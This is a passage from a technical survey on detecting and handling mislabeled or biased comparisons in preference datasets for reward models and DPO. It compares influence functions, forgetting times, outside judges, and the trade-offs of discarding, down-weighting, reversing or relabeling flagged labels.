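Like missing features and corrupted labels, annotators' limited attention can lead to a mistaken model. Xing's model multiplies the true margin by attention and adds a default tilt. It draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the cost of gathering information. The attention multiplier is the inverse of that cost.

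Earlier, 73% of annotators chose the program with a security hole because they shared a bias towards longer programs, so the log-odds for the safe one were −1. At least two other explanations would also fit that result.

| Explanation | True margin for the safe program | Attention | Default tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "unsafe" program really is better | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Few annotators notice the hole, and they tend to favour longer programs | 4 | 0.05 | −1.2 |
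| Everyone notices the hole but has a strong habit of favouring longer programs | 4 | 1 | −5 |

Xing proves that this ambiguity is general. For any rewards and any attention multipliers, some set of default tilts reproduces the observed choices exactly. Even without default tilts, any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair will fit if attention can vary freely between pairs. Passive comparisons therefore can't separate reward, attention and default tilts without further assumptions, regardless of the number of labels or the size of the reward model.

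When annotators judge some pairs more carefully than others, the fitted ranking can be wrong even if the majority is right on every pair. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators compare B with C carefully and the other two pairs carelessly, so the log-odds are 2.0 for B over C but only 0.4 for A over B and for A over C. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts B ahead of A by about 0.12. The correct labels from the 60% of annotators who prefer A to B then have a negative fitted margin, and a rule that flags every label contradicting the model would flag this majority. R3M at λ = 0.85 would leave these labels alone because their margin is only slightly negative.

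Xing found inconsistency around cycles in Chatbot Arena votes. It accounts for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The estimated excess over noise is largest for coding prompts, where flaws may take more effort to find. That fits the theory, but differences in taste could also explain it.

Collecting more labels is an expensive way to make up for low attention, because when attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which response is better. It may be cheaper to give annotators more time or direct them to the relevant line of code. Response times and eye movements could also help show whether the two responses were close in quality or the feature that decided between them was hidden.

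### Judges from outside the dataset

A learner can also use evidence beyond its own fitted margin, most simply from a judge trained on other data. Yeh and Li compared three ways of choosing labels to remove: the lowest average margins from reward models trained on the same dataset, GPT-4o's judgment alone, and a majority vote of six public reward models. They trained Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset and scored its responses with a separate reward model.

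| Dataset | No cleaning | Own margins | GPT-4o | Six outside models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.33 | 6.11 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.19 | 4.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.93 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.66 | 6.83 |

The committee scored best on all four datasets. But these scores measure detection only indirectly, and the reward model that assigned them may favor the same responses as the committee. The scores can also be erratic. Removing only the labels that all six models rejected, a subset of those removed by majority vote, lowered the PKU-SafeRLHF score to 3.27.

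Outside judges can help preserve a correct label about a feature that is rare in one dataset but common in the judges' training data. A model trained on thousands of security holes may agree with the expert's label when the local learner contradicts it. Judges are less useful for flaws that they also miss, and a committee biased toward long answers would confirm the corrupted labels in the padding example. Disagreement with an outside model therefore doesn't prove that a label is wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that, in most task categories of the open DPO datasets it examined, an independent reward model disagreed with a non-negligible share of the labels. Some of these labels may be correct but belong to hard comparisons.

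### A small set of trusted labels

Expert labels can help even if experts check only a few comparisons. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, start with a small validation set of trusted comparisons. They then estimate how the loss on this set would change if one training label had slightly more weight:

influence = −(gradient of the validation loss)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the label's loss).

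H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It accounts for how easily each combination of the model's parameters can change. A positive influence means the label worsens predictions on the trusted set.

Unlike the fitted margin, influence can be evidence that a label is correct even when the label contradicts the model. If the model wrongly prefers padded answers, a correct label favouring a short, accurate answer has a negative margin, but training on it lowers the loss on trusted comparisons of the same kind. A masked label favouring a padded answer raises that loss despite its positive margin.

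To test this, Min and colleagues flipped 6.6% of 15,000 HH-RLHF labels to favour longer responses. Their trusted set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better response was helpful and short. Influence detected the flips with an AUC of 0.80, compared with about 0.6 for other scores, including the reward model's own confidence. For flips that favoured flattery, the AUC was 0.71. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough to detect biased labels accurately, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted comparisons from HelpSteer2, the AUC fell to 0.62.

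The researchers then applied the method to the original labels and asked people to check the 100 most harmful ones, along with 100 chosen at random.

| Labels checked | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful by influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Wrong labels were more than three times as common in the first group, but over half of the suspects were correct labels or ties. This may be partly because the trusted set contained only comparisons that the shorter answer won. In the padding example, if a learner measures only length, all 750 labels for longer answers would hurt its performance on such a set, including the 600 correct ones. The learner still needs a way to tell padding from detail, and the developer has to guess which bias to look for.

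The human check also provides information that margins and influence can't. Experts who examine a comparison carefully can spot a hidden flaw, and if they are allowed to answer "tie", they can tell close calls from wrong labels.

### What learning and forgetting reveal

Another approach follows each example through training. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, developed an early version for ordinary classification:

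1. Split the data in half and train a network on the first half until it classifies every example as labeled.
2. Continue training on the second half only.
3. Record when the network stops giving each example from the first half its original label.

The network forgets mislabeled examples quickly, rare ones slowly and complex ones hardly at all. This may be because the second half of the data contains many ordinary examples that contradict a wrong label, but few that contradict a correct label on something unusual. When 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, were changed at random, forgetting time identified the wrong labels with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.90 for measures based on the first round of training.

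Forgetting time can therefore rescue rare examples with their own features. It is much less reliable when a correct label contradicts a common shortcut. In a test that separated horses from aeroplanes, horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds were among the first examples the network forgot. Their labels were right, but the network relied on the background, and it learned the same shortcut again from the second half of the data. The short, accurate answers would probably be forgotten early too, since the learner would also learn to favour length from the second half of the preference data.

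Later researchers applied related ideas to preferences. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, recorded each comparison's average loss and how much the loss varied between training epochs. They found three groups:

- **Robust** comparisons, the majority, have a low loss.
- **Non-robust** comparisons have a high loss, and the model usually contradicts their labels.
- **Ambiguous** comparisons have a loss that varies widely, and the model's predictions are close to random.

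When Zhang and colleagues read ambiguous comparisons, they found that many were pairs that people also struggle to tell apart. Variation in the loss can therefore help a detector avoid treating some close calls as corrupted, although the researchers class both the ambiguous and non-robust groups as noise. It does not help with correct labels that depend on a rare feature, because labels that the model keeps contradicting end up in the non-robust group with the flipped ones.

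A reward model that filters its own training data can reinforce its mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues train two models together, and each picks the low-loss comparisons from which the other learns. With 40% of the HH-RLHF labels flipped at random, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, from 64.4% to 74.4%. A single model that filtered its own data reached 67.6%. The second model helps when the two make different mistakes, as they may with random flips. If both learn from the same annotators to prefer longer answers, each will filter out the comparisons that could correct this preference in the other.

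## What discarding flagged comparisons costs and gains

All of these detectors flag some clean comparisons, so a developer who deletes everything they flag loses correct labels along with corrupted ones. The harm depends on what the reward model could have learned from the lost comparisons, and on whether the remaining labels still represent people's preferences fairly.

### How much one comparison can teach

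Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown parameter. It adds up over independent comparisons, and if the total is I, the standard error of a good estimate is about 1/√I. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the two responses differ by one unit in the feature whose weight we want to learn. If the true margin is d, one label carries information

σ(d) σ(−d).

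A label's Fisher information about the reward weight is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. To estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.2, a learner needs 100 comparisons at a margin of 0 or about 1,400 at a margin of 4. Each label at a margin of 4 adds little because annotators pick the better response 98% of the time and would do almost the same if the weight were slightly larger.

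Random flips widen the gap. Let e be a known flip rate and P = (1 − e) σ(d) + e σ(−d) the probability that the label names the better response. The information becomes

(1 − 2e)² [σ(d) σ(−d)]² / [P(1 − P)].

| True margin | No flips | 10% flips | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.115 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11% |

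The information a clear comparison gives about the weight comes from rare honest errors, which occur about 18 times in 1,000 at a margin of 4. If 10% of labels are flipped, these errors are hard to distinguish from the flips. One tied comparison gives as much information as 14 clear ones without flips and 81 with them. If half of a clean dataset had a margin of 0.5 and the other half a margin of 4, the close half would hold 93% of the information, and deleting it would make the standard error 3.8 times as large.

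These figures assume equal feature differences, which is often unrealistic. Information grows with the square of the feature difference, and the two thank-you notes differ very little in any feature. If they differed by a tenth of a unit, their label would provide 0.0025, a seventh of what the clear comparison provides. Close calls are valuable when the two options differ a great deal but balance out, such as a dull, accurate explanation and a vivid one with a small mistake. Those labels show how much of one quality people will give up for another.

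### Direction and scale

Suppose one reward weights accuracy at 2 and clarity at 1, and another weights them at 4 and 2. Both rank every pair of responses in the same order, so they have the same direction. They differ in scale because every margin is twice as large under the second.

Luo and colleagues argue that clear comparisons determine the reward's direction, since their labels are almost always right whatever the scale, and that close calls determine its scale. Close calls are especially important when some labels are flipped. Suppose one reward is double another and 10% of labels are flipped. In 1,000 comparisons with a margin of 4 under the smaller reward and 8 under the larger, about 114 labels will favor the worse response under the smaller reward and 100 under the larger. But the larger reward would also produce 114 if the flip rate were 11.4%. At margins of 0.5 and 1, the counts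 are 402 and 315. The larger reward could produce 402 wrong labels only if the flip rate were 29%, so a learner with even a rough idea of the flip rate can tell the rewards apart. Exact ties provide no information about scale, because a margin of zero stays zero when the reward is doubled.

Flipped labels on close comparisons also distort the reward scale. When the true margin is 1, flipping 10% of labels lowers the share that favor the better response from 73% to 68%, and an ordinary learner estimates the margin as 0.78. No detector can identify those flips, so Luo and colleagues expect them to bias every estimate of the scale, including their own.

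In their simulations, the relative error in the table measures the distance between the learned and true weights, so it includes errors in both direction and scale. The angle, in radians, measures only the error in direction.

| Method | Relative error, random flips | Angle, random flips | Angle, flips on clear comparisons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.150 |
| Trimming | 0.410 | 0.383 | 0.095 |
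| L1 outlier variables | 0.393 | 0.377 | 0.121 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 0.377 | 0.111 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.092 |
| Fit to unflipped labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.078 |

With random flips at rates from 10% to 40%, trimming the worst-fitting comparisons removed a third of the relative error but did not improve the direction. An angle of 0.383 leaves a relative error of at least 0.374 even when the scale is perfect, so trimming corrected most of the error in scale, partly because the researchers tuned every method on clean labels. When the flips fell only on clear comparisons, trimming cut the angle from 0.150 to 0.095, close to the 0.078 of a fit to the unflipped labels. Discarding therefore improves the ranking mainly when the wrong labels are on clear comparisons.

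Random flips have a similar effect on neural reward models. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that swapping 10% of the HH-RLHF labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5, though its margins shrank much faster. With 10% of labels swapped, the model changed its preferred response on 11% of the test pairs. Since its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, it must have gone from right to wrong on about 6.1% of the pairs and from wrong to right on 5.2%.

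Whether the reward's scale matters depends on how the reward is used. A system that generates many responses and returns the highest-scoring one needs only the ranking. RLHF with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards, so inflated margins push the trained model further from the reference model. A developer can offset uniform inflation by raising β, but not inflation that affects some kinds of comparison more than others.

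### Filtering by size and filtering by disagreement

Some researchers use "difficult examples" to mean comparisons between about equally good responses, and they filter by the size of the margin. Others use the phrase for comparisons whose labels differ from the learner's predictions.

If a filter discards comparisons based on the size of the margin, and does not depend on which response won, the remaining comparisons still follow the Bradley-Terry model. At a margin of 2, about 12% of the remaining labels therefore name the worse response, and a learner can still infer the correct margin. The learner loses the information in the discarded comparisons.

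Dropping labels that disagree with the learner removes labels from only one side of a comparison. Suppose 100 people judge the same pair, and 60 choose A and 40 choose B, so the estimated margin is log(60/40) = 0.41. If the learner predicts A and the developer drops half of the labels for B, the estimate rises to log(60/20) = 1.10, even though every label was clean. The estimate rises in the same way when the labels come from 100 comparisons that the learner treats as alike, with one label each.

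Dropping a share q of the dissenting labels adds log(1/(1 − q)) to the estimated margin, whatever its original size. For q = ½ this adds 0.69, which turns a margin of 0.2 into 0.89 and a margin of 4 into 4.69. The distortion is therefore proportionally largest on close comparisons. At q = 1 the remaining labels all agree, and only regularization or the end of training keeps the margin from growing.

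When some labels are flipped, it is right to drop a few comparisons. With a true margin of 1 and 10% of labels flipped, about 685 of 1,000 labels favor the better response and 315 favor the worse one. Dropping 63 of the 315 brings the estimated margin back to 1.

So far the learner has favoured the right response. If it wrongly favoured B in the 60-to-40 example, dropping half of the labels for A would leave 30 against 40, and the estimated margin would fall from 0.41 to −0.29. Disagreement filtering would then also reverse the estimated preference, and the remaining labels would support the learner's mistake.

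### Training with and without the suspects

Three groups tested deletion on language models:

- The filtering baseline of Bukharin and colleagues trains one model with DPO, keeps only the comparisons whose fitted margin exceeds a threshold, and trains a second model on those. It drops close calls and contradicted labels together.
- Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split the data in half, train a DPO model on each half and measure its loss on the other half. They repeat this three times, average the losses, and keep the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest loss. They call the method Selective DPO.
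- Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, repeated that selection using the published losses and a newer judge, GPT-4.1.

Selective DPO ranks examples by the loss −log σ(m), where m is the fitted margin. This is much the same as ranking by the margin itself, so the hardest examples are those whose labels disagree most with the models' predictions. Each model scores only labels it did not train on, so it cannot have memorised them.

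The first two rows of the table give win rates against the model as it was before preference training. AlpacaEval 2 measures win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts, and its length-controlled version corrects for judges' bias toward long answers. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Experiment | Measure | DPO on all data | DPO after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues, dialogue | Win rate | 59.9% | 55.1% |
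| Bukharin and colleagues, summaries | Win rate | 57.7% | 62.6% |
| Gao and colleagues, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Gao and colleagues, Mistral-7B | GSM8K accuracy | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Pang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Pang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 16.8% | 30.4% |

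In the dialogue test, filtering did more harm than the win rate alone shows. Based on the published scores, the share of losses rose from 11.2% to 20.2%, so the win rate minus the loss rate fell by almost 14 points. For summaries, the same measure rose by 3.4 points, about one standard error. R3M also flagged far fewer dialogue labels than summary labels, which is weak evidence that the dialogue data had fewer gross errors.

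Gao and colleagues report the largest gains. They took most of their baseline figures from an earlier paper, but they also ran controlled comparisons on four models and two datasets. Training on only the easier examples gave better results each time. Once they had removed the hard examples, presenting the rest in order of difficulty made little difference.

The gains may partly reflect longer responses. In the test by Pang and colleagues, Selective DPO nearly doubled the win rate before correction for length, but its length-controlled win rate was slightly below that of DPO. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. One would expect this if the scoring models had learned to favour length, since they would then rank correct labels for short answers among the hardest.

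Better results after filtering also don't prove that the deleted labels were bad. One filter in Yeh and Li's benchmark doesn't use the labels at all. It tags each prompt by topic and intent and keeps 6,000 prompts with varied tags. Models trained on that subset scored higher than models trained on the full data on three of the four datasets. They also scored higher on all four than models trained after removing the comparisons with the lowest fitted margins, though the lead on UltraFeedback was tiny. A smaller, more varied set of prompts can apparently help as much as cleaning the labels.

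ROPO, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2025, discards comparisons during training. As Luo and colleagues describe it, ROPO learns a non-negative weight for each comparison under a budget for how much data to retain, so it can drop a label but not reverse it. If the budget is below 100%, some comparisons must lose weight even when every label is right. ROPO's theory guarantees that the algorithm converges but doesn't guarantee that it drops the right comparisons.

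### Were the difficult examples mislabeled?

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult examples are mostly too hard for the model rather than mislabeled. To test this, they reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of a dataset of 7,000 comparisons and trained Mistral-7B on the modified dataset. Performance still dropped when training reached those examples, so they concluded that label errors were not the main cause of the drop.

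This test can't rule out that a large minority of the difficult labels were wrong. Reversing all of them can help only if more than half are wrong to begin with. If 30% were wrong, for example, reversal would make 70% wrong. In another test, the researchers reversed only the labels that a separate reward model rejected. This raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B from 15.1% to 15.4% and that of Llama-3-8B from 18.2% to 19.1%, far less than deletion did.

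They also looked at a few examples. At the 60th percentile of difficulty, near the point where performance began to fall, the labels they show are correct but the tasks need special skills. In one example, the task is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The preferred response gives the right total, and the other misreads both numbers. Among the hardest examples, the labels look wrong. In one, the task is only to punctuate a text, but the response labeled as better is a long essay on the ferry route the text mentions, and the rejected one is a correctly punctuated line. A cut-off at 50% or 60% therefore removes clear errors along with correct comparisons that a small model can't yet judge.

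Larger models could use more of the difficult examples. Across ten runs for each size of Qwen-2.5, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. This suggests, but does not show, that the difficult examples were not simply mislabeled, since a larger model should gain nothing from mislabeled examples. Larger models may also tolerate wrong labels better, as they did in *Aligning to Illusions*.

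Deleting flagged comparisons may reduce accuracy on GSM8K. Mistral-7B's accuracy halved after filtering, which Gao and colleagues say happened because mathematics problems are common among the difficult examples and because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test does not accept. When they kept 60% of the data instead of 50%, accuracy recovered to 28.6%. The other three models lost between 0.8 and 6.1 points relative to DPO. A general chat benchmark would not reveal such a loss.

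### Small margins and the training objective

Pang and colleagues define the difficulty of an UltraFeedback pair as the gap between the ratings a language model gave its two responses. The higher-rated response is always labeled as preferred, so this gap can't show disagreement with the label.

Llama-3-8B was first trained with DPO separately on three sets of 5,000 pairs, with large, medium and small rating gaps. Results got worse as the gap shrank. This seems to contradict the Fisher calculation, but that calculation assumes that the feature differences are equal and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. A half-point gap between two ratings may be mostly rating error.

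DPO may also handle pairs of similar responses badly, even when the label is right. Its loss depends only on the difference between the change in the winner's log-probability and the change in the loser's. If training makes the winner half as likely and the loser a tenth as likely, the margin grows even though both responses have become less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and Pang and colleagues cite earlier work that found it often occurs with similar pairs.

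MixDPO trains on most pairs with DPO, starting with the largest gaps. For the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps, it drops the comparison and uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the preferred response. One test compared three ways of handling these hard pairs after the same DPO stage: continuing with DPO, stopping training, or switching to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gave the best length-controlled win rate.

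| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO, hardest tenth | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |
| MixDPO, hardest quarter | 6.5% | 25.5% | |
| MixDPO, hardest half | 3.8% | 2.6% | |

The benefit depends on the threshold. Fine-tuning on the hardest tenth of the pairs helped, but fine-tuning on half of them left the model with a lower win rate than before preference training (10.2%). On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, even the best version did worse than DPO.

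These results show that the hard pairs contain useful text, but not that their labels are useful. Fine-tuning uses only the winning response, so the label only determines which response the model imitates. When two responses are almost equally good, imitating the losing one might work nearly as well. Training on the losing responses from the same 7,387 pairs would show whether it does.

In another of their experiments, they used DPO to train on 2,000 tied pairs, meaning pairs with identical ratings, once with two good responses per pair and once with two bad ones. Llama-3-8B's win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% with the good pairs and 7.6% with the bad pairs. Mistral-7B's rose from 1.2% to 2.4% and 1.9% respectively, so forced choices between equally rated responses did not harm every model.

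Some developers seek out close comparisons. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, train a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it picks a winner. They start with about 109,000 comparisons and keep only those whose label matches a much larger model's choice. They use 50,000 of these for initial training. For reinforcement learning, they have the new reward model judge each remaining pair eight times and keep the pairs it gets right two to six times.

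Reinforcement learning of this kind compares several attempts at the same problem. If training rewards only correct verdicts and all eight attempts are correct, there is no difference between them to learn from. When a share p of the verdicts is correct, their variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at one half, as is the Fisher information of a label. The drawback of the selection is that Chen and colleagues also drop pairs that the larger model has already confirmed but the reward model gets right at most once in eight attempts, and these are probably hard correct comparisons.

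### Whether errors on close or clear comparisons do more harm

*Aligning to Illusions* used HH-RLHF to test whether wrong labels on close comparisons are harmless, which would let a developer ignore the errors that detectors can't find. It reversed either the 30% of labels with the highest margins or the 30% with the lowest, trained reward models on each version, and counted how often their preferred response differed from that of a reward model trained on the original labels.

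| Labels reversed | Test pairs with a changed preference, DeBERTa |
|---|---|
| 30%, highest margins | 23% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, lowest margins | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Reversing the lowest-margin labels did almost as much damage as randomising the whole dataset. Gemma-2-2B, which is over 20 times larger, showed the same pattern.

The Bradley-Terry model instead predicts that reversing labels has a larger effect on clear comparisons than on close calls. With a linear reward, reversing one label shifts the total gradient by the pair's full feature difference, whatever the margin. These shifts add up on clear comparisons, because nearly all the original labels favour the better response, but mostly cancel on close calls, where the original labels are nearly random. Reversing every label at a true margin of 0.2 reduces the share favouring the better response from 55% to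 45%, while at a margin of 4 it reduces the share from 98% to 2%.

One possible explanation is that many of the low-margin pairs were hard because the difference between the options was difficult to detect, rather than because the options were nearly equal. Their labels would then contain real information about subtle features, and reversing all of them would teach the model the opposite. The paper suggests that close calls drive most of the learning. This holds for correct labels, because a clear comparison stops changing the model once the model has learned it, but a reversed label on a clear comparison changes the model more than either kind of correct label. Reversed preferences on the hardest 30% of pairs also cannot account for the whole effect, because 40% of the test preferences changed.

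The paper doesn't specify which model supplied the margins or whether they were ranked by absolute size or signed value, which makes the result hard to interpret. The experiment would be worth repeating with margins from several independent annotators. If the finding holds, deleting the most strongly contradicted labels would leave the most harmful errors in place.

Errors are probably more common on such pairs. In another experiment in the paper, 50 people chose between two responses and then had to justify their choice, but on some trials the page showed them the rejected response instead. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. Several language models acting as judges also accepted a false account of their choice more often when their original preference was weak.

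### What to do with a flagged comparison

Deletion is only one possible response to a flag. To compare the responses, suppose a detector flags 20 of the 40 labels for B in the 60-to-40 example. If all 20 flags are wrong, the true margin is log(60/40) = 0.41. If all are right, annotators chose A 80 times, a fault reversed 20 of those labels, and the true margin is log(80/20) = 1.39.

| Response to the 20 flags | Estimated margin | Error if all flags are wrong | Error if all flags are right | Share of right flags that makes it exact |
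|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.41 | 0 | −0.98 | 0% |
| Down-weight by half | 0.69 | +0.29 | −0.69 | 33% |
| Cap the pull at 0.3 | 0.73 | +0.33 | −0.66 | 38% |
| Treat as ties | 0.85 | +0.44 | −0.54 | 50% |
| Discard | 1.10 | +0.69 | −0.29 | 75% |
| Reverse | 1.39 | +0.98 | 0 | 100% |
| Replace with a new label | 0.94 or 1.15 | +0.54 | −0.23 | 75% |
| Add a new label and keep the old one | 0.41 or 0.55 | 0 | −0.84 | 0% |

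Treating a label as a tie here means counting it as half a vote for each response. The two estimates in the last two rows differ because new annotators follow the true preference, which depends on whether the flags are right.

Among the methods that use no new labels, reducing the harm from wrong flags always reduces the benefit from right ones. Discarding amounts to assuming that the flagged labels, once corrected, would divide like the remaining 80, of which 75% favour A. It therefore gives the correct margin only if 75% of the flags are right. The required share is lower for closer pairs and higher for clearer ones.

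With real detectors, often fewer than 75% of flags are right. In the language-model experiment by Luo and colleagues, between 24% and 50% were right, so they down-weighted suspect labels instead of reversing them, a choice the table supports. Capping a label's influence can be even gentler. With R3M's cap at 0.85 instead of 0.3, the 20 labels keep their full influence, because the influence of a mild contradiction never reaches the cap.

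Reversing flagged labels is the riskiest response. Yeh and Li tried both removing and reversing the labels flagged by five detectors on four datasets. Removal gave a higher average reward than reversal in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Removal did better than no cleaning in 13 cases, while reversal did so in only 3. The largest difference between removal and reversal was on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removing the labels that a majority of six reward models rejected gave a score of 8.48 and reversing them gave 3.18.

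The experiment may exaggerate the harm of reversing flagged comparisons. Before DPO, Yeh and Li fine-tune each model to reproduce the preferred responses in its dataset. When both responses to a prompt are bad, removing the pair keeps both out of fine-tuning, while reversing it replaces one bad example with another.

Reversing a wrongly flagged label can affect the learner's ranking of responses or only its confidence. If the learner ranks the two responses correctly and the label was an honest error on a close call, the reversed label is correct. The ranking does not suffer, but the learner becomes overconfident. If the label was correct and the learner was mistaken, as could happen with one of the 20 labels for short, accurate answers, reversal trains the model towards the mistake.

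Relabeling adds information, but the usual method, which replaces each flagged label with a new one, is also biased. If the 20 flagged labels are clean, new annotators will choose A about 60% of the time, so about 12 of the 20 will switch from B to A. Annotators don't recheck the labels for A, so none of those can switch to B, and the count moves from 60–40 to 72–28. Keeping the old labels and adding the new ones gives 72–48, which leaves the estimated margin unchanged at 0.41. This protects the clean labels, but it corrects real flips slowly because each corrupted label still counts.

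Having an expert examine a pair closely can work better than collecting another ordinary vote. Min and colleagues had people check 100 suspect comparisons, of which 47 were mislabeled, 38 were correct and 15 were ties. Reversing all 100 would have left 38 wrong labels instead of 47, and discarding them would have removed the 38 correct comparisons. Using the checkers' verdicts would correct the 47, keep the 38 and mark the 15 as ties, but would require 100 careful judgments.
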